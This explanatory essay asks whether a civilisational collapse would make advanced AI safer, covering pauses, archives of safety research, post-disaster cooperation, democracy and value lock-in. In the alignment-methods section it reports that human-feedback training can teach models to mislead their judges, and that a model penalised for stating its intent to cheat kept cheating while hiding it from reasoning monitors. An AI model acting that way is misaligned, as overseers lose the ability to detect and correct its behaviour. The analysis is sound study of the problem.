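People can delay AI without destroying industry, and several recent proposals explain how. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. Tens of thousands of people signed the statement. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites polling in which 64% of Americans thought superintelligence should wait until developers could show it was safe and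 controllable.

The most detailed plan for a halt is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitored those above 10²². Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. The coalition would also restrict research into better training methods, because these would let people build dangerous systems with less compute. Existing AI would stay in use during the halt, which could last for decades.

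The 10²⁴ limit is low enough that the data center described earlier, powered by one surviving 100-megawatt dam, could pass it in about ten hours. Under the agreement, inspectors would know about a site that large. After a collapse, there might be no inspectors, and rival governments would have no reliable way to find out what was happening there.

The bigger difference between a pause and a collapse is what people could do with the time. During a pause, safety researchers would be alive and paid, and they could run experiments on existing models. Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers have a system capable of advanced AI but before they release it widely, because researchers can then study the system itself. He thinks it might therefore be best to reach that point quickly and pause there. A collapse before that point would interrupt the research before its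 most productive period, and a later one could cut researchers off from the system.

A government can also end or extend a pause as evidence comes in. In one of Bostrom's models, developers test their system repeatedly, releasing it early if it keeps passing and waiting longer if it keeps failing. They do better on average than developers who follow a fixed schedule. A collapse would end when somebody managed to rebuild the power grid and chip factories, regardless of what anyone had learned about safety by then.

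Scher and colleagues concede that their proposed pause would give up useful AI, put industry under financial strain, end the American lead and create some risk of authoritarian abuse, and that the political will for it does not yet exist. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* quotes a warning from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". But the paper uses game theory to argue that countries might still stop out of self-interest, because a moratorium becomes a real option once the expected harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence exceeds the expected benefit of getting there first.

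Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause in AI development could backfire. Some apply only to deliberate policies, such as companies complying on paper while the real risks remain, or governments cheating on a treaty. But many of the others would be worse in a collapse. He worries that a pause could cause a recession that makes people see the world as a fight over limited resources, that military projects could continue in secret, that better methods could accumulate and cause a sudden jump in AI abilities later, and that a temporary halt could become permanent. An industrial collapse would cause a far deeper slump than any AI treaty, and it could easily leave armies in control of whatever compute survived.

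A full halt may not be necessary. The AI Futures Project suggests milder rules, such as reserving 25% of a company's compute for published safety research, or making its AI researchers work with models that are nine months old. Among one kind of policy in Gan's scenario, the one that sacrifices the least value has the company spend 7.5 months on safety research before it resumes development. This policy keeps the monthly danger under a fixed limit and delays each advance by no more than a year, and customers lose about 4% of the value they would have received from AI over five years. Nobody has tried it, and real companies might find it much harder, but that loss is trivial compared with losing the world's industry.

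### Could anyone be right to welcome a collapse?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and is one of the best-known pessimists about AI, wrote in *Time* in March 2023 that governments should make preventing extinction from AI a higher diplomatic priority than preventing a full nuclear exchange. He added that allied nuclear powers should accept some risk of such an exchange if necessary to reduce the risk of large AI training runs.

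This was a claim about priorities and about how far governments should go to enforce a ban. He did not recommend a nuclear war or say that one would leave humanity better off. Many far less pessimistic people would agree that extinction is worse than a nuclear war with survivors who could rebuild. The main disagreement is about how likely AI is to cause extinction and how much risk of war governments should accept to prevent it.

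A collapse would not help even if Yudkowsky's pessimism were justified either. If AI had a 99% chance of killing everyone whether or not a collapse came first, a collapse with a 97% chance of recovery and a 200-year delay would slightly lower humanity's chance of survival, from 1% to 0.95%. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI call for a global ban on advanced AI. Bostrom thinks they still want humanity to build superintelligence eventually, with help from people genetically engineered to be exceptionally intelligent. That plan requires working governments, chip inspectors and advanced biology, all of which a collapse would probably destroy.

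Tomasik argues against ever supporting a catastrophe, even if a calculation of its benefits and harms favored it. Many people care deeply about preventing the immediate harm, and he argues that disregarding their concern would be inefficient, and unwise by any reasonable rule for living together in a society. He also doubts that a catastrophe would ever be the best way to achieve anyone's goals. In his view, anyone who concluded otherwise should look for ways to improve the future that people with other values could also accept.

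His argument is mostly about cooperation and may seem too weak on its own. Killing billions of people without their consent would be wrong even if nobody were left to object. Most moral traditions would condemn it whatever benefits it promised to later generations.

The calculation is also far too sensitive to its assumptions to justify causing a collapse. At p = 10%, lowering the chance of recovery from 97% to 90% is enough to rule out any benefit, and nobody knows that chance to within seven percentage points. Anyone who caused a collapse to get a safer second attempt at AI would be certain to kill billions of people for a benefit they could only guess at. Either a pause or more safety research could reduce the risk from AI without those deaths.

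## Would safety knowledge survive as well as the knowledge of how to build AI?

Safety knowledge would probably survive somewhat less well than the knowledge of how to build AI. The main ideas of both would likely outlast a collapse of a few decades, but the skill of testing whether an AI system is safe is more fragile, because fewer people have it and a company can sell AI without it.

### Why the imbalance matters more than the total loss

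After a collapse, a second attempt at AI would be more dangerous if people relearned how to build it before they relearned how to make it safe. If they lost both kinds of knowledge equally, they could forget a great deal without adding to the danger, because they would have to relearn both. One reader made this point about a draft that William MacAskill had posted for comment. The draft asked how much alignment knowledge a collapse would destroy, and the reader thought MacAskill should ask how that loss compares with the loss of knowledge about AI in general.

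Suppose that when the collapse comes, developers have done 15 years of work towards advanced AI and have 3 years of work left. Safety researchers started later, so they have done 10 years and have 8 left. The table shows the work remaining once people have suitable computers again.

| What survives | Building work left | Safety work left | When safety is ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 years | 8 years | 5 years too late |
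| Neither | 18 years | 18 years | On time, if both start together |
| Only building knowledge | 3 years | 18 years | 15 years too late |
| Only safety knowledge | 18 years | 8 years | 10 years early |

If both kinds of knowledge survived, the second attempt to build AI would start roughly where the first stopped. People would have decades to study the safety literature while they rebuilt chip factories, but few models to test their ideas on.

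If neither kind of knowledge survives, the builders face the original problem again with fewer resources. In the example, they still do better than if they had kept both, because safety research no longer starts five years late. That may be too hopeful, because much alignment research consists of experiments on capable models, so some of it can't begin until those models exist.

In the worst case in the table, only the knowledge of how to build AI survives. A company could then follow an old recipe to a powerful system with almost no idea what might go wrong. But the reader who raised the imbalance later suggested that this case might be less bad, because people could make models to study early on, and that might help alignment more than old alignment papers would. This assumes that scarce compute would stop anyone from racing ahead in the meantime.

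Keeping only safety knowledge would be the safest outcome, but it is also the hardest to imagine. Safety papers describe the systems they study, often in detail, so anyone who kept them would learn a fair amount about building AI. The reverse is easier to imagine, because a manual on building AI can easily leave out safety.

### MacAskill's case for expecting a loss

MacAskill thinks the survivors would lose most alignment knowledge unless somebody made a special effort to save it. His argument has three steps.

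He first notes that most alignment work (papers, lab notes, code and saved models) is stored on drives that decay without power. He then argues that surviving files might be useless without compatible chips and software, and that the old machines would no longer work by the time people could run a data center again. Finally, he considers tacit knowledge, such as which training tricks worked, how to interpret a model's confusing behavior, and what failed and why. Few researchers have this knowledge, and a collapse that killed 90–99% of people would kill most of them and leave the rest struggling to survive.

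The first two steps apply equally to knowledge of how to build AI, which is stored on the same kinds of drives and needs the same software. They are reasons to expect a large loss of both kinds of knowledge, but not a greater loss of one than the other, since only the last step is specific to safety knowledge.

Knowledge is more likely to be lost when few people have it. Suppose 20 people have mastered some safety technique and 200 have mastered a technique for training larger models. If a collapse kills 90% of people at random, there is a 12% chance that no expert in the safety technique survives, and practically no chance of losing all 200 experts in the other. If it kills 99%, the chance of losing every expert is 82% for the safety technique and 13% for the training technique. Real deaths would not be random, and many alignment researchers live around San Francisco or London, so losing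 those two cities could do more damage than these figures suggest.

### How long the records would last

MacAskill's draft says that unpowered consumer solid-state drives keep data for a few years and hard disks for longer. His claims about storage need checking, because he wrote the draft in about a day and relied very heavily on AI.

The figure for solid-state drives is about right for a new drive but too high for a worn one. JEDEC, the chip industry's standards body, requires a consumer drive to keep its data without power for a year at 30°C and a data-center drive to do so for three months at 40°C, according to VAST Data's *Risk of Data Retention on Solid State Devices Stored Without Power*. AnandTech's *The Truth About SSD Data Retention* explains that these minimums are for drives that have already used up their rated amount of writing. A new drive can typically hold data for up to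 five years, according to a Micron datasheet, *Data Retention*. KIOXIA's *Understanding NAND Flash Memory Data Retention* (2024) reports that wear and heat both shorten the time before errors appear. AI companies repeatedly save copies of their models during training, so some of their drives would already be worn when the power failed.

Dicks's *Computer hard disks and diskettes*, a Canadian Conservation Institute guide, gives hard disks a lifespan of 2 to 5 years. But the storage company Iron Mountain finds that only about a fifth of the 1990s disks its clients ask it to work on are unreadable, according to Mix's *Inside Iron Mountain* (2024). The Canadian figure is closer to how long a careful archivist should trust a disk, while Iron Mountain's shows how many can still be read after two or three decades. However, Iron Mountain's technicians have equipment for almost any old format, which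 survivors of a collapse would lack.

Hard disks probably last longer on a shelf than solid-state drives, as MacAskill says. Bodoh (2025), in *Fiscal Year 2025 Archive Media Trade Study*, written for the US Geological Survey, expects the opposite because the magnetic coating on hard disks deteriorates, but Iron Mountain's experience with thousands of old disks is better evidence than his expectation.

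Magnetic tape may last longer than either. Older guidance in CLIR's *Life Expectancy* put its lifespan at 10 to 30 years, but Fujifilm, which sells tape, reports joint research with the Library of Congress in which old audio tape looked likely to remain playable for up to 100 years. It also cites tests showing that the signal on modern data tape is stable for at least 50 years. The drives that read the tapes are a bigger problem. An LTO-9 drive, a common type released in 2021, can read tapes from only one earlier generation, and Bodoh notes that obsolete drives become difficult and expensive to maintain after ten years.

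A recent data recovery tested both the tape and MacAskill's claim about old software. In 2025, people at the University of Utah found a tape from the 1970s containing Unix V4, an early operating system, but the university no longer had a machine that could read it. SIGGRAPH's *UNIX V4 and the Utah Teapot* recounts that a curator at the Computer History Museum used a modified drive to record the raw magnetic signal, and software then recovered the data. The tape was in immaculate condition. Fudzilla's *Unix v4 clawed back from a 1970s tape* (2025) adds that the system now runs in SimH, a program that imitates old computers.

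So fifty-year-old software can run on new machines, but this recovery needed a museum, a specialist and decades of work by enthusiasts. The core of Unix V4 is also only about 27 kilobytes, and the software that AI companies use today is far larger. People would not need all of it, though. In 2023 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote a program of about 700 lines that can run a version of Meta's Llama 2 model.

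Film and paper avoid most of these problems. Hackaday's *Why did GitHub ship all our software off to the Arctic* (2020) describes an archival film that is officially rated for 500 years but should last at least 1,000. The longer figure comes from simulated aging tests by Piql, the film's maker, according to New Atlas' *GitHub buries 21 TB of open source data in an Arctic archive*. No film of this kind is anywhere near that old. A comment on *Announcing the EA Archive* cites an estimate of a few hundred years for acid-free paper, but surviving books are better evidence. Of the roughly 180 Bibles that Gutenberg printed in the 1450s, most of them on paper, about 49 survive. However, people have taken unusually good care of those, and cheap modern paper can turn brittle within a lifetime.

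These lifetimes suggest that many records would survive ten or twenty years without maintenance. If recovery took a century or more, people would have to rely on paper, film and whatever they had kept copying.

### Would people copy the records, or dig them up?

MacAskill's readers replied that people could keep copying the files to new drives. One compared digital data to DNA, which outlives the people who carry it. Copying a few gigabytes costs almost nothing, so this would work unless society lost the ability to make storage and computers for a very long time.

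The arithmetic supports this reply if there are enough copies. If each disk has a one-in-five chance of being unreadable when somebody tries it, five independent copies would all fail about once in 3,000 cases. A well-known paper on language models is on far more than five disks, but an AI company's internal report on a failed safety test might be on only two. The chance of losing both would then be 1 in 25, or much higher if the same disaster hits both.

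Popular knowledge is the most likely to survive because it has the most copies. The creator of the EA Archive, a volunteer project to preserve writing about effective altruism, imagines a war that spares only New Zealand. The country's libraries and laptops would still hold a huge amount of general information, but anything too obscure to have a copy there would be lost. Introductions to machine learning would easily survive, but many safety papers might not.

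Another of MacAskill's readers thinks the most important algorithmic insights in AI could fit into a small book, if people were prepared to do a lot of tedious work to implement them. That is plausible, but it mainly suggests that knowledge of how to build AI would survive. A small book could also hold the main ideas of alignment, but whether that would be enough depends on how much of alignment is practice rather than ideas.

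Matt Putz, a visiting scholar at the research group Forethought, makes the strongest argument that the knowledge would be recovered. He expects a recovering civilization to invest heavily in studying the one before it. Historians would be fascinated, and investors could make a lot of money by learning which technologies had succeeded and funding them early. People would therefore work hard to overcome obstacles such as unreadable drives, especially once they were close to building advanced AI themselves.

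Putz is probably right that people would dig for the old knowledge, but a company would pay more for a method that halves the cost of training than for a study of how models mislead their testers. It might still find both on the same drive, and reading the study would take little extra effort. Putz also points out that people might invest in AI earlier the second time because they would know it could work, which would leave less time for safety research to catch up.

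### Could survivors rebuild today's alignment methods?

Survivors might not need the old records if they could rediscover alignment. According to another reply to MacAskill, many alignment methods closely resemble the methods that make AI capable, so people who rediscovered one would probably find the other. The strength of this argument varies considerably across three alignment methods that developers used in 2025 and 2026.

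Training on human feedback is the best example of safety knowledge that might survive. OpenAI described its version in a 2022 paper on a model called InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the model's attempts. OpenAI trained a second model to predict their rankings, then trained the first to give answers that the second scored highly. For the largest model, this took less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3.

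A competent team could rebuild this method from the paper, though not quickly. In 2022 Shengyi Huang and colleagues listed 37 details that matter when implementing PPO, the learning algorithm OpenAI used. They found many of these by studying working code, because published descriptions leave them out. The method should also work on very different AI systems, as long as people can judge the results and the system can learn from a score.

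Builders would have a commercial reason to look for training on human feedback too, since it helps turn a program that continues text into a useful assistant. But it rewards answers that people like, so a system can learn to please or mislead the people who judge it. The problem gets worse as AI becomes more capable than those people. Survivors who rediscovered only this method might have a system that seemed aligned but no good way to check whether it was.

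Looking inside the model is one way to check. Researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break down the model's internal activity into millions of features, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts. In 2024 Anthropic used this method on its Claude 3 Sonnet model and found many features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge.

The papers explain the method well enough for other researchers to have used it on openly available models. With some changes, it would probably work on other kinds of neural network, but it might be useless for an AI built on some other principle. The findings are much less durable than the method, because a list of Claude's features is of little use without that model, and a new model would have to be studied from the beginning. Builders could still sell an AI without using the method, so they would have less reason to reinvent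 it.

**Reading the model's reasoning** is easier to reinvent but less likely to work on rebuilt AI. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers use other models to search that text for signs of cheating. A single paragraph could explain the idea. But the method works only if the AI reasons in language that people can read and the text reflects what the AI is really doing. Engineers who rebuilt AI on scarce hardware might choose a design that reasons in numbers because it is more efficient, which would leave them no text to check.

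In 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that when they penalized a model for writing down its intention to cheat, it often kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. That result can be recorded in one sentence, but a team that didn't know about it might penalize such statements, see them disappear and conclude that the model had become honest.

Judging by these methods, MacAskill's critics are right about the basic techniques, which can be written down and which developers would often rediscover along with AI itself, but he is right about the experience needed to make them work and to notice when they have failed. Developers would also be more likely to rediscover techniques that make AI more useful to customers, so the second attempt at AI could produce well-mannered systems long before anyone could tell whether they were safe.

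Even if a complete record of safety research survived, the alignment problem would still be unsolved. As of 2026, no method reliably aligns AI that is much more capable than the people overseeing it.

### What existing archives contain

The best-known long-term archive of software is the GitHub Arctic Code Vault. On February 2, 2020, GitHub, a company that hosts programmers' code, copied every active public project on its site. According to GitHub's *Arctic Code Vault*, its partner Piql wrote the 21 terabytes of data to 186 reels of film and stored the reels in a disused coal mine in Svalbard, Norway, 250 meters deep in the permafrost.

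Nearly all the data is in compressed, machine-readable patterns, but each reel has a guide that people can read by eye. The guide, quoted in IFLScience's *An Apocalypse-Proof Arctic Vault Has Just Received 21 Trillion Bytes Of Code*, says that decoding the data without computers is possible in theory but would be "very tedious and difficult." GitHub later added the Tech Tree, a mostly human-readable collection about computers and the technologies behind them. The Tech Tree is less helpful than it could be because it consists almost entirely of existing works. Arctic World Archive's *The GitHub Tech Tree* quotes the program's founding director as saying that nobody wrote them for unknown readers in the distant future. The vault also received the full text of Wikipedia in five languages, according to GitHub's *If you don’t make it beautiful, it’s for sure doomed*.

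GitHub gave reels of its most popular projects to libraries in Oxford, Alexandria and Stanford, so survivors might not have to reach Svalbard (GitHub, 2020). In a separate test, it had 6,000 popular projects written onto glass, which could last far longer than film but takes advanced equipment to read (GitHub, 2020).

Somebody who had only the vault would learn much more about building AI than about making it safe, because the snapshot was taken before almost all research on aligning large language models. Under its rules for choosing projects, the vault should contain PyTorch and TensorFlow, the main tools for building neural networks at the time, and the code for OpenAI's GPT-2. It should also have OpenAI's 2019 code for training GPT-2 on human preferences, a forerunner of the InstructGPT method, but the snapshot is older than InstructGPT itself and GPT-3.

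The EA Archive is much smaller and simpler. Its creator asks volunteers, especially in places likely to escape a nuclear war, to keep copies on their own computers or flash drives. According to *About the EA Archive*, the core collection is 2 gigabytes, and the plain text of every post on the EA Forum, which includes a lot of writing about AI risk, is only about 100 megabytes. Flash drives are a weak choice because they lose data the same way solid-state drives do, so the volunteers would have to keep recopying the files.

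Saving the text of the safety literature in a more durable form would be cheap. According to the comment that gives the lifetime of paper, Piql's film costs about $30 per gigabyte, so 100 megabytes would cost $3 and the whole core collection $60, before storage fees. Printed at 3,000 characters a page, 100 megabytes would fill about 80 books of 400 pages.

MacAskill recommends storing the key alignment insights in several places, on paper, microfilm or etched metal. When a reader asked whether someone should print and store AI safety papers, he replied that it could be very valuable for its cost. Another reader, who already maintained an archive, offered to add a collection of safety papers if anyone had one, but said they hadn't updated the archive for a couple of years.

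A library of safety papers would also teach people something about building AI, but that is a small drawback if AI textbooks are likely to survive anyway. The most useful archive would focus on what those textbooks leave out, above all the safety methods that failed and how researchers discovered that they failed.

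## Would a recovering world handle AI more wisely or less?

If industry came back within a few years, a recovering world would probably handle AI somewhat worse than today's world does. After a collapse lasting several generations, we have no good basis for predicting whether it would handle AI better or worse. Much would depend on whether the countries that rebuilt AI cooperated, and on what governments and values they had by then.

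### Would countries cooperate or race?

Rivals that kept some compute might race during the collapse, but another race could start much later, when several countries were again close to advanced AI. In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Brian Tomasik expects one mainly because of the history of nuclear weapons. The Second World War led to the American Manhattan Project, which needed over 130,000 people and cost about $26 billion in 2013 dollars, and to Germany's unfinished project. The Soviet, British, French and Chinese programs belong to the Cold War. India wanted a bomb because of its conflict with China, Pakistan because of its 1971 war with India, and Israel because of its conflicts with its neighbors. Tomasik argues that war tends to bring in public money, make governments willing to take risks to finish first, and create hostility that makes cooperation difficult.

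His list leaves out the countries that gave up their weapons or programs. Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan all had dangerous neighbors and worked towards a bomb, but stopped before building one. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. South Korea and Taiwan stopped largely because the United States, which protected them, insisted on it. So conflict makes a race likely but not certain, and a strong ally can sometimes prevent one. A recovering world might have no country strong enough to do that.

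Bad information about rivals makes technology races worse. The United States built the atomic bomb partly out of fear that Germany would get there first, although the German project never came close. After a collapse, governments would have fewer satellites, diplomats and traveling scientists through which to learn what their rivals were doing, so they could easily overestimate a rival's progress on AI in the same way.

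Everyone would also know how valuable AI was. Before the 2020s, most governments paid little attention to advanced AI because few officials believed anyone could build it soon. People who had read about the AI systems of 2026 would take it seriously from the start. The Soviet Union had only a small nuclear program until the bombing of Hiroshima proved that the weapon worked. Stalin then made the program a top priority, and Soviet scientists tested a bomb four years later.

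The same knowledge could also help. Matt Putz thinks that if people knew how far an earlier civilization had got with AI, the politics of AI would be radically different and the problem plausibly easier. Governments could start negotiating decades before anyone had a system worth fighting over, which they didn't do the first time.

The best practical reason for hope is that the first new chip factories would be easy to find, since they would be few and use a lot of electricity. William MacAskill, in an essay for Forethought, notes that these factories and their lithography machines are slow to build, which gives bargaining power to places that already have them, such as Taiwan and the Netherlands. After a collapse, one country might own the only advanced chip factory. It could sell chips only to buyers who accepted inspections, or keep them all for itself.

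Inspectors would find large groups of older chips easier to detect. The treaty that MIRI proposed would require monitoring for any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which fit in two servers and draw about 11 kilowatts. Matching them would take about 4,000 K20X chips from 2012, which would draw nearly a megawatt. That much power is hard to hide in a country short of electricity. But if the training methods of 2026 survived, as few as 5,000 of those older chips could train a model that matches GPT-4 in a year, so inspectors would have to watch fairly ordinary chip factories as well as the most advanced ones. Rivals that had just fought a war might also refuse to let inspectors in.

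### What happened after 1945

The end of the Second World War is the best historical test of whether a catastrophe makes countries cooperate. Tomasik compares the idea that a catastrophe could do this to vaccination, in which a smaller harm protects against a larger one. He cites the United Nations, which governments founded to prevent another such war.

Governments signed the United Nations charter in June 1945, about three weeks before the first nuclear test. The General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, set up a commission on atomic energy. That June, the United States offered to give up its nuclear weapons to an international authority once a system of inspections and penalties was working. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons destroyed first. The talks failed, and the two countries spent the next four decades in an arms race.

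Conditions for cooperation on nuclear weapons were about as good in 1946 as they are ever likely to be. Tens of millions of people had just died in the war, Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what the bomb could do, only the United States had it, and countries could discuss it at the new United Nations. But the main victors had given themselves vetoes there, which built in deadlock from the start. After another catastrophe, the survivors might abolish today's vetoes, but whoever was strongest then would probably demand new ones.

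Western Europe did much better. In 1951 France, West Germany and four neighbors agreed to put their coal and steel industries, on which any war effort depended, under a common authority. France and Germany, which had fought three wars between 1870 and 1945, have not fought each other since. Their agreement is the closest precedent for a jointly run chip factory. But the six countries had American aid and protection and a common enemy in the Soviet Union, and countries recovering from a global collapse might have none of these.

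Tomasik himself thinks that wars usually lead to more wars, and that this tendency is generally stronger than the vaccination effect. The First World War led to both the League of Nations and, twenty years later, the Second World War. No two great powers have fought a full-scale war against each other since 1945, which is evidence against his view, though historians disagree about whether to credit the United Nations, nuclear weapons or something else.

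### Would the disaster serve as a warning?

Nick Beckstead doubts that survivors of a collapse would become more careful about dangerous technology in general, because people tend to learn narrow lessons. In his GiveWell post, he observes that people often cite the 1918 influenza when they argue for better defenses against disease, but it did much less to make anyone wary of nuclear weapons. By the same reasoning, people would learn to protect their electrical transformers after a collapse that began with a solar storm, but it is hard to see why they would become more careful about AI.

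Even the narrow lesson may not last. MacAskill thinks the world is not much better prepared for a pandemic than it was before Covid-19, and in some ways is worse prepared, because pandemics have become a partisan issue and confidence in vaccines seems to have fallen. One of his readers replied that earlier pandemics probably improved the response to Covid-19, citing the speed of vaccine development. Both could be right, since scientists may learn from a disaster even when voters and governments do not.

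A collapse that people blamed on AI would be a far more relevant warning. This could happen if AI agents carried out the cyberattack that brought down the grid, or if countries went to war over who would build advanced AI first. The 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident shows that a disaster can change policy for decades. Italians voted against nuclear power the following year, and Italy soon closed its last reactors. But Chernobyl's undamaged reactors went back into service, and the last one ran until December 2000, because Ukraine needed the electricity. Poor countries may find it hard to act on a warning even when they understand it well. If AI seemed able to restore medicine or food production, a recovering country would be under similar pressure to use it.

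### Do disasters make people less trusting?

Treaties are easier to make when people trust strangers and institutions. The evidence on how disasters affect that trust is mixed, and all of it comes from disasters much smaller than a global collapse.

The most worrying finding is that the 1918 influenza, which killed up to 100 million people, probably lowered survivors' trust in other people permanently. Aassve, Alfani and colleagues (2021) concluded this in *Epidemics and trust*, using the General Social Survey, a survey of Americans' attitudes. They also concluded that survivors who moved to the United States passed this lower trust on to their descendants. If a pandemic can do that, a collapse that killed billions might leave people suspicious of one another for generations.

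Nobody measured this kind of trust in 1918, however. The study used surveys from 1978 to 2018 to infer how much earlier generations trusted people, according to the economics blog post *The impact of epidemics on generalised trust* (2021). This inference is indirect, and families who emigrated may differ from those who stayed. Alfani also suggests that a strong government response to an epidemic could increase solidarity, though in Bocconi University's *The Social Effects of the Spanish Flu* he calls this "a highly hypothetical scenario."

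Covid-19 seems to have had little effect on people's trust in others. *Trusting Others During a Pandemic* compared trust during the pandemic with the level expected from earlier data. The average was 6.6 on a scale from 0 to 10. After weighting, that was 0.04 points below the expected level, a difference too small to distinguish from no change.

The Ebola epidemic in Liberia did more damage to trust. *The impact of the Ebola virus disease (EVD) epidemic on agricultural production* describes a survey in which almost 45% of respondents said their trust in the government had declined during the epidemic, and almost 42% said the same about their village chiefs. People who reported Ebola in or near their own community trusted Liberian institutions less than people who did not.

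These results are not directly comparable, because trusting strangers is different from trusting a government. But they fit the idea that people lose faith in institutions that fail to protect them. In a global collapse, most governments would fail to provide food, water and medicine, so Liberia is probably the better guide. But a government that kept its people fed while its neighbors starved could gain support.

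Research on conflict points in a similar direction. *Contention, Cooperation, and Context* (Canavan and Ide, 2024) reviewed studies from 2000 to 2022 on whether disasters linked to natural hazards affect political conflict. It found that 78% of the studies gave at least some evidence of an effect, and a small majority, 55%, found a higher risk of conflict. These counts don't measure the size of the effect.

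Canavan and Ide found most support for the idea that disasters cause conflict when people feel deprived compared with others. They also found that disasters can reduce conflict, because enemies sometimes cooperate on relief and people may lack the resources to fight. After a collapse, people might at first be too poor to fight. Conflict could then become more likely as some regions recovered faster than others and could afford armies again, which is also when they would be getting closer to AI. However, almost all of the research covers Africa and Asia, and in the disasters it covers, the rest of the world could still send help.

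### Would democracy and open societies return?

Even a peaceful recovering world might have worse governments than today's. Beckstead thinks the last few centuries have brought unparalleled social progress, including the spread of democracy, the abolition of slavery, women's equality and lower rates of violence. Nobody knows exactly what caused this progress. He compares the situation to growing a sapling without understanding how saplings work. The grower can't be sure it will thrive after losing 40% of its branches.

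Past disasters offer little reassurance. By the estimates he cites, the two world wars and the 1918 influenza each killed 5% of the world's population or less. The Black Death may have killed between 17% and 45%, but it came before most of the progress he wants to protect. He particularly fears that a catastrophe would leave open societies much weaker relative to authoritarian ones.

MacAskill has the same worry, for two reasons. A catastrophe might destroy existing democracies, and he thinks the world is more democratic today than it would usually be if history were rerun. He also expects people to be less cooperative, trusting, impartial and open to new moral ideas afterwards.

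OscarD (2026) argues in *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?* that both writers are too confident. The essay, written in September 2025, imagines a nuclear war followed by a severe nuclear winter that reduces the world population below one billion. Australia, New Zealand, southern South America and possibly South Africa would probably suffer least, because they are far from likely targets and produce a lot of food relative to their populations. These places are unusually democratic, so democracies might survive better than dictatorships.

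That argument depends on the type of collapse. If electromagnetic pulses or a cyberattack shut down the world's electricity without a nuclear winter, distance from the bombs would matter less, and rich democracies would lose more of what they rely on than countries where many people still farm by hand. Australia and New Zealand would still have plenty of farmland, but they import most of their fuel.

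OscarD also tried to estimate how often democracy arises independently. The AI model Claude compiled a list of 74 major civilizations and scored each for how democratic it was and how much it owed to earlier democracies. By this count, democracy arose independently about four times: in ancient Greece, ancient India, among the Iroquois, and in Tlaxcala in Mexico. OscarD concludes that if more than a few dozen independent societies survived, at least one would probably develop some democratic elements.

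The arithmetic supports this conclusion, if the count is right. Four out of 74 is 5.4%. If each surviving society had that chance, at least one of 36 would develop democracy with a probability of

1 − (1 − 0.054)³⁶ ≈ 86%.

But the outcome for AI depends on whether the first society to rebuild it is a democracy, and that condition is much harder to meet. With four democracies and 70 other societies, each democracy would have to be 17.5 times as likely as each of the others to rebuild AI first for there to be an even chance that a democracy did so. If each democracy were ten times as likely, that chance would be only 36%.

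The count is weak evidence, as OscarD acknowledges. An AI model chose the civilizations and the scores, and OscarD quickly checked only the borderline cases. People can reasonably disagree about whether one society learned from another and about what counts as a democracy, since ancient Athens excluded women and slaves. The count may also be irrelevant, because democracy might have arisen with industry even without ancient examples, and survivors who remembered elections would not have to invent them. OscarD thinks these memories could last for tens or hundreds of years, but perhaps not thousands.

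OscarD also argues that democracies would grow faster, drawing on *Why Nations Fail*, in which the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that countries do better in the long run when many people share in political power. *Democratic Resilience*, part of a review of research on societal collapse, lends some support. It reports that societies with more political participation tended to recover better from past catastrophes such as large volcanic eruptions, and that democracies have generally managed recent crises better than other governments.

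However, a summary of *Why Nations Fail* that Tomasik quotes makes an exception for economies far behind the most advanced technology, where governments that exploit their people can also produce growth. The Soviet Union, for example, industrialized quickly under Stalin. A recovering world would be in the same position for most of its recovery, because it would be rebuilding machines that people had already invented. If the exception holds, democracies might have little advantage until the world had caught up with the 2020s, and by then it would be close to advanced AI.

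It is also unclear which kinds of people would do best. Ruthless people might survive the first months by looting, but OscarD expects communities that cooperate to do better over several years. That seems right within communities, though a group whose members cooperate with each other can still be brutal to outsiders.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks. OscarD expects a rebuilt civilization to be democratic, with values about as good as today's, but probably agrees with MacAskill that it would be less democratic on average than the present world. OscarD mainly objects to how confidently others have predicted a decline.

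### How AI could make bad values permanent

If a recovering world had worse values, they might still improve later, as Europe's did after the 1940s. But advanced AI could lock those values in. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), another essay by MacAskill, explains how such lock-in might work.

Suppose one government dominates the world and wants its constitution to last forever. It trains an AI system to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, and puts the system in charge of the police and the army, which by then consist largely of robots and software. It stores copies of the model weights in several places so no accident can destroy them all. If later versions change as they learn, the original can check that they still have the same goals. MacAskill says this would be like raising the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask them what the US Constitution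 means.

So far, the deaths of dictators have limited how long dictatorships last. MacAskill imagines Stalin making a digital copy of his mind, or training an AI system to imitate him closely, and then filling the government and army with copies. A ruler might also be able to choose the values of new citizens, most of whom MacAskill expects to be digital. Such a ruler would have little need for secret police, because nobody would want to rebel.

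All of this requires AI that reliably does what its makers intend. Solving alignment would therefore make AI takeover less likely but would not prevent lock-in, and a cruel government could benefit from alignment research as much as a good one. Robin Hanson's blog post *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* objects that even a power that ruled Earth for a very long time would have to compete with alien civilizations in about a billion years. That may be a fair objection to the claim that lock-in would last forever, but it would not help people living under such a government before then.

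Denkenberger and colleagues point to a delay in which bad values would fade before AI returns. How much this delay would protect people depends on how quickly values change. If the harm to people's values halves every 30 years, 79% of it would remain after ten years, but only 1% after 200 years. If it halves every 100 years, a quarter would remain after 200 years. The study of the 1918 influenza offers some evidence that lost trust can persist after the people who lost it have died.

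A short interruption therefore seems worst for people's values, because AI would return while they were still grieving, frightened and perhaps living under emergency rule. A longer interruption would give these effects time to fade, but good effects would fade too. After 200 years, survivors' descendants might have lost their ancestors' hatred of a neighboring country, but also any caution learned from the disaster and any memory of free elections.

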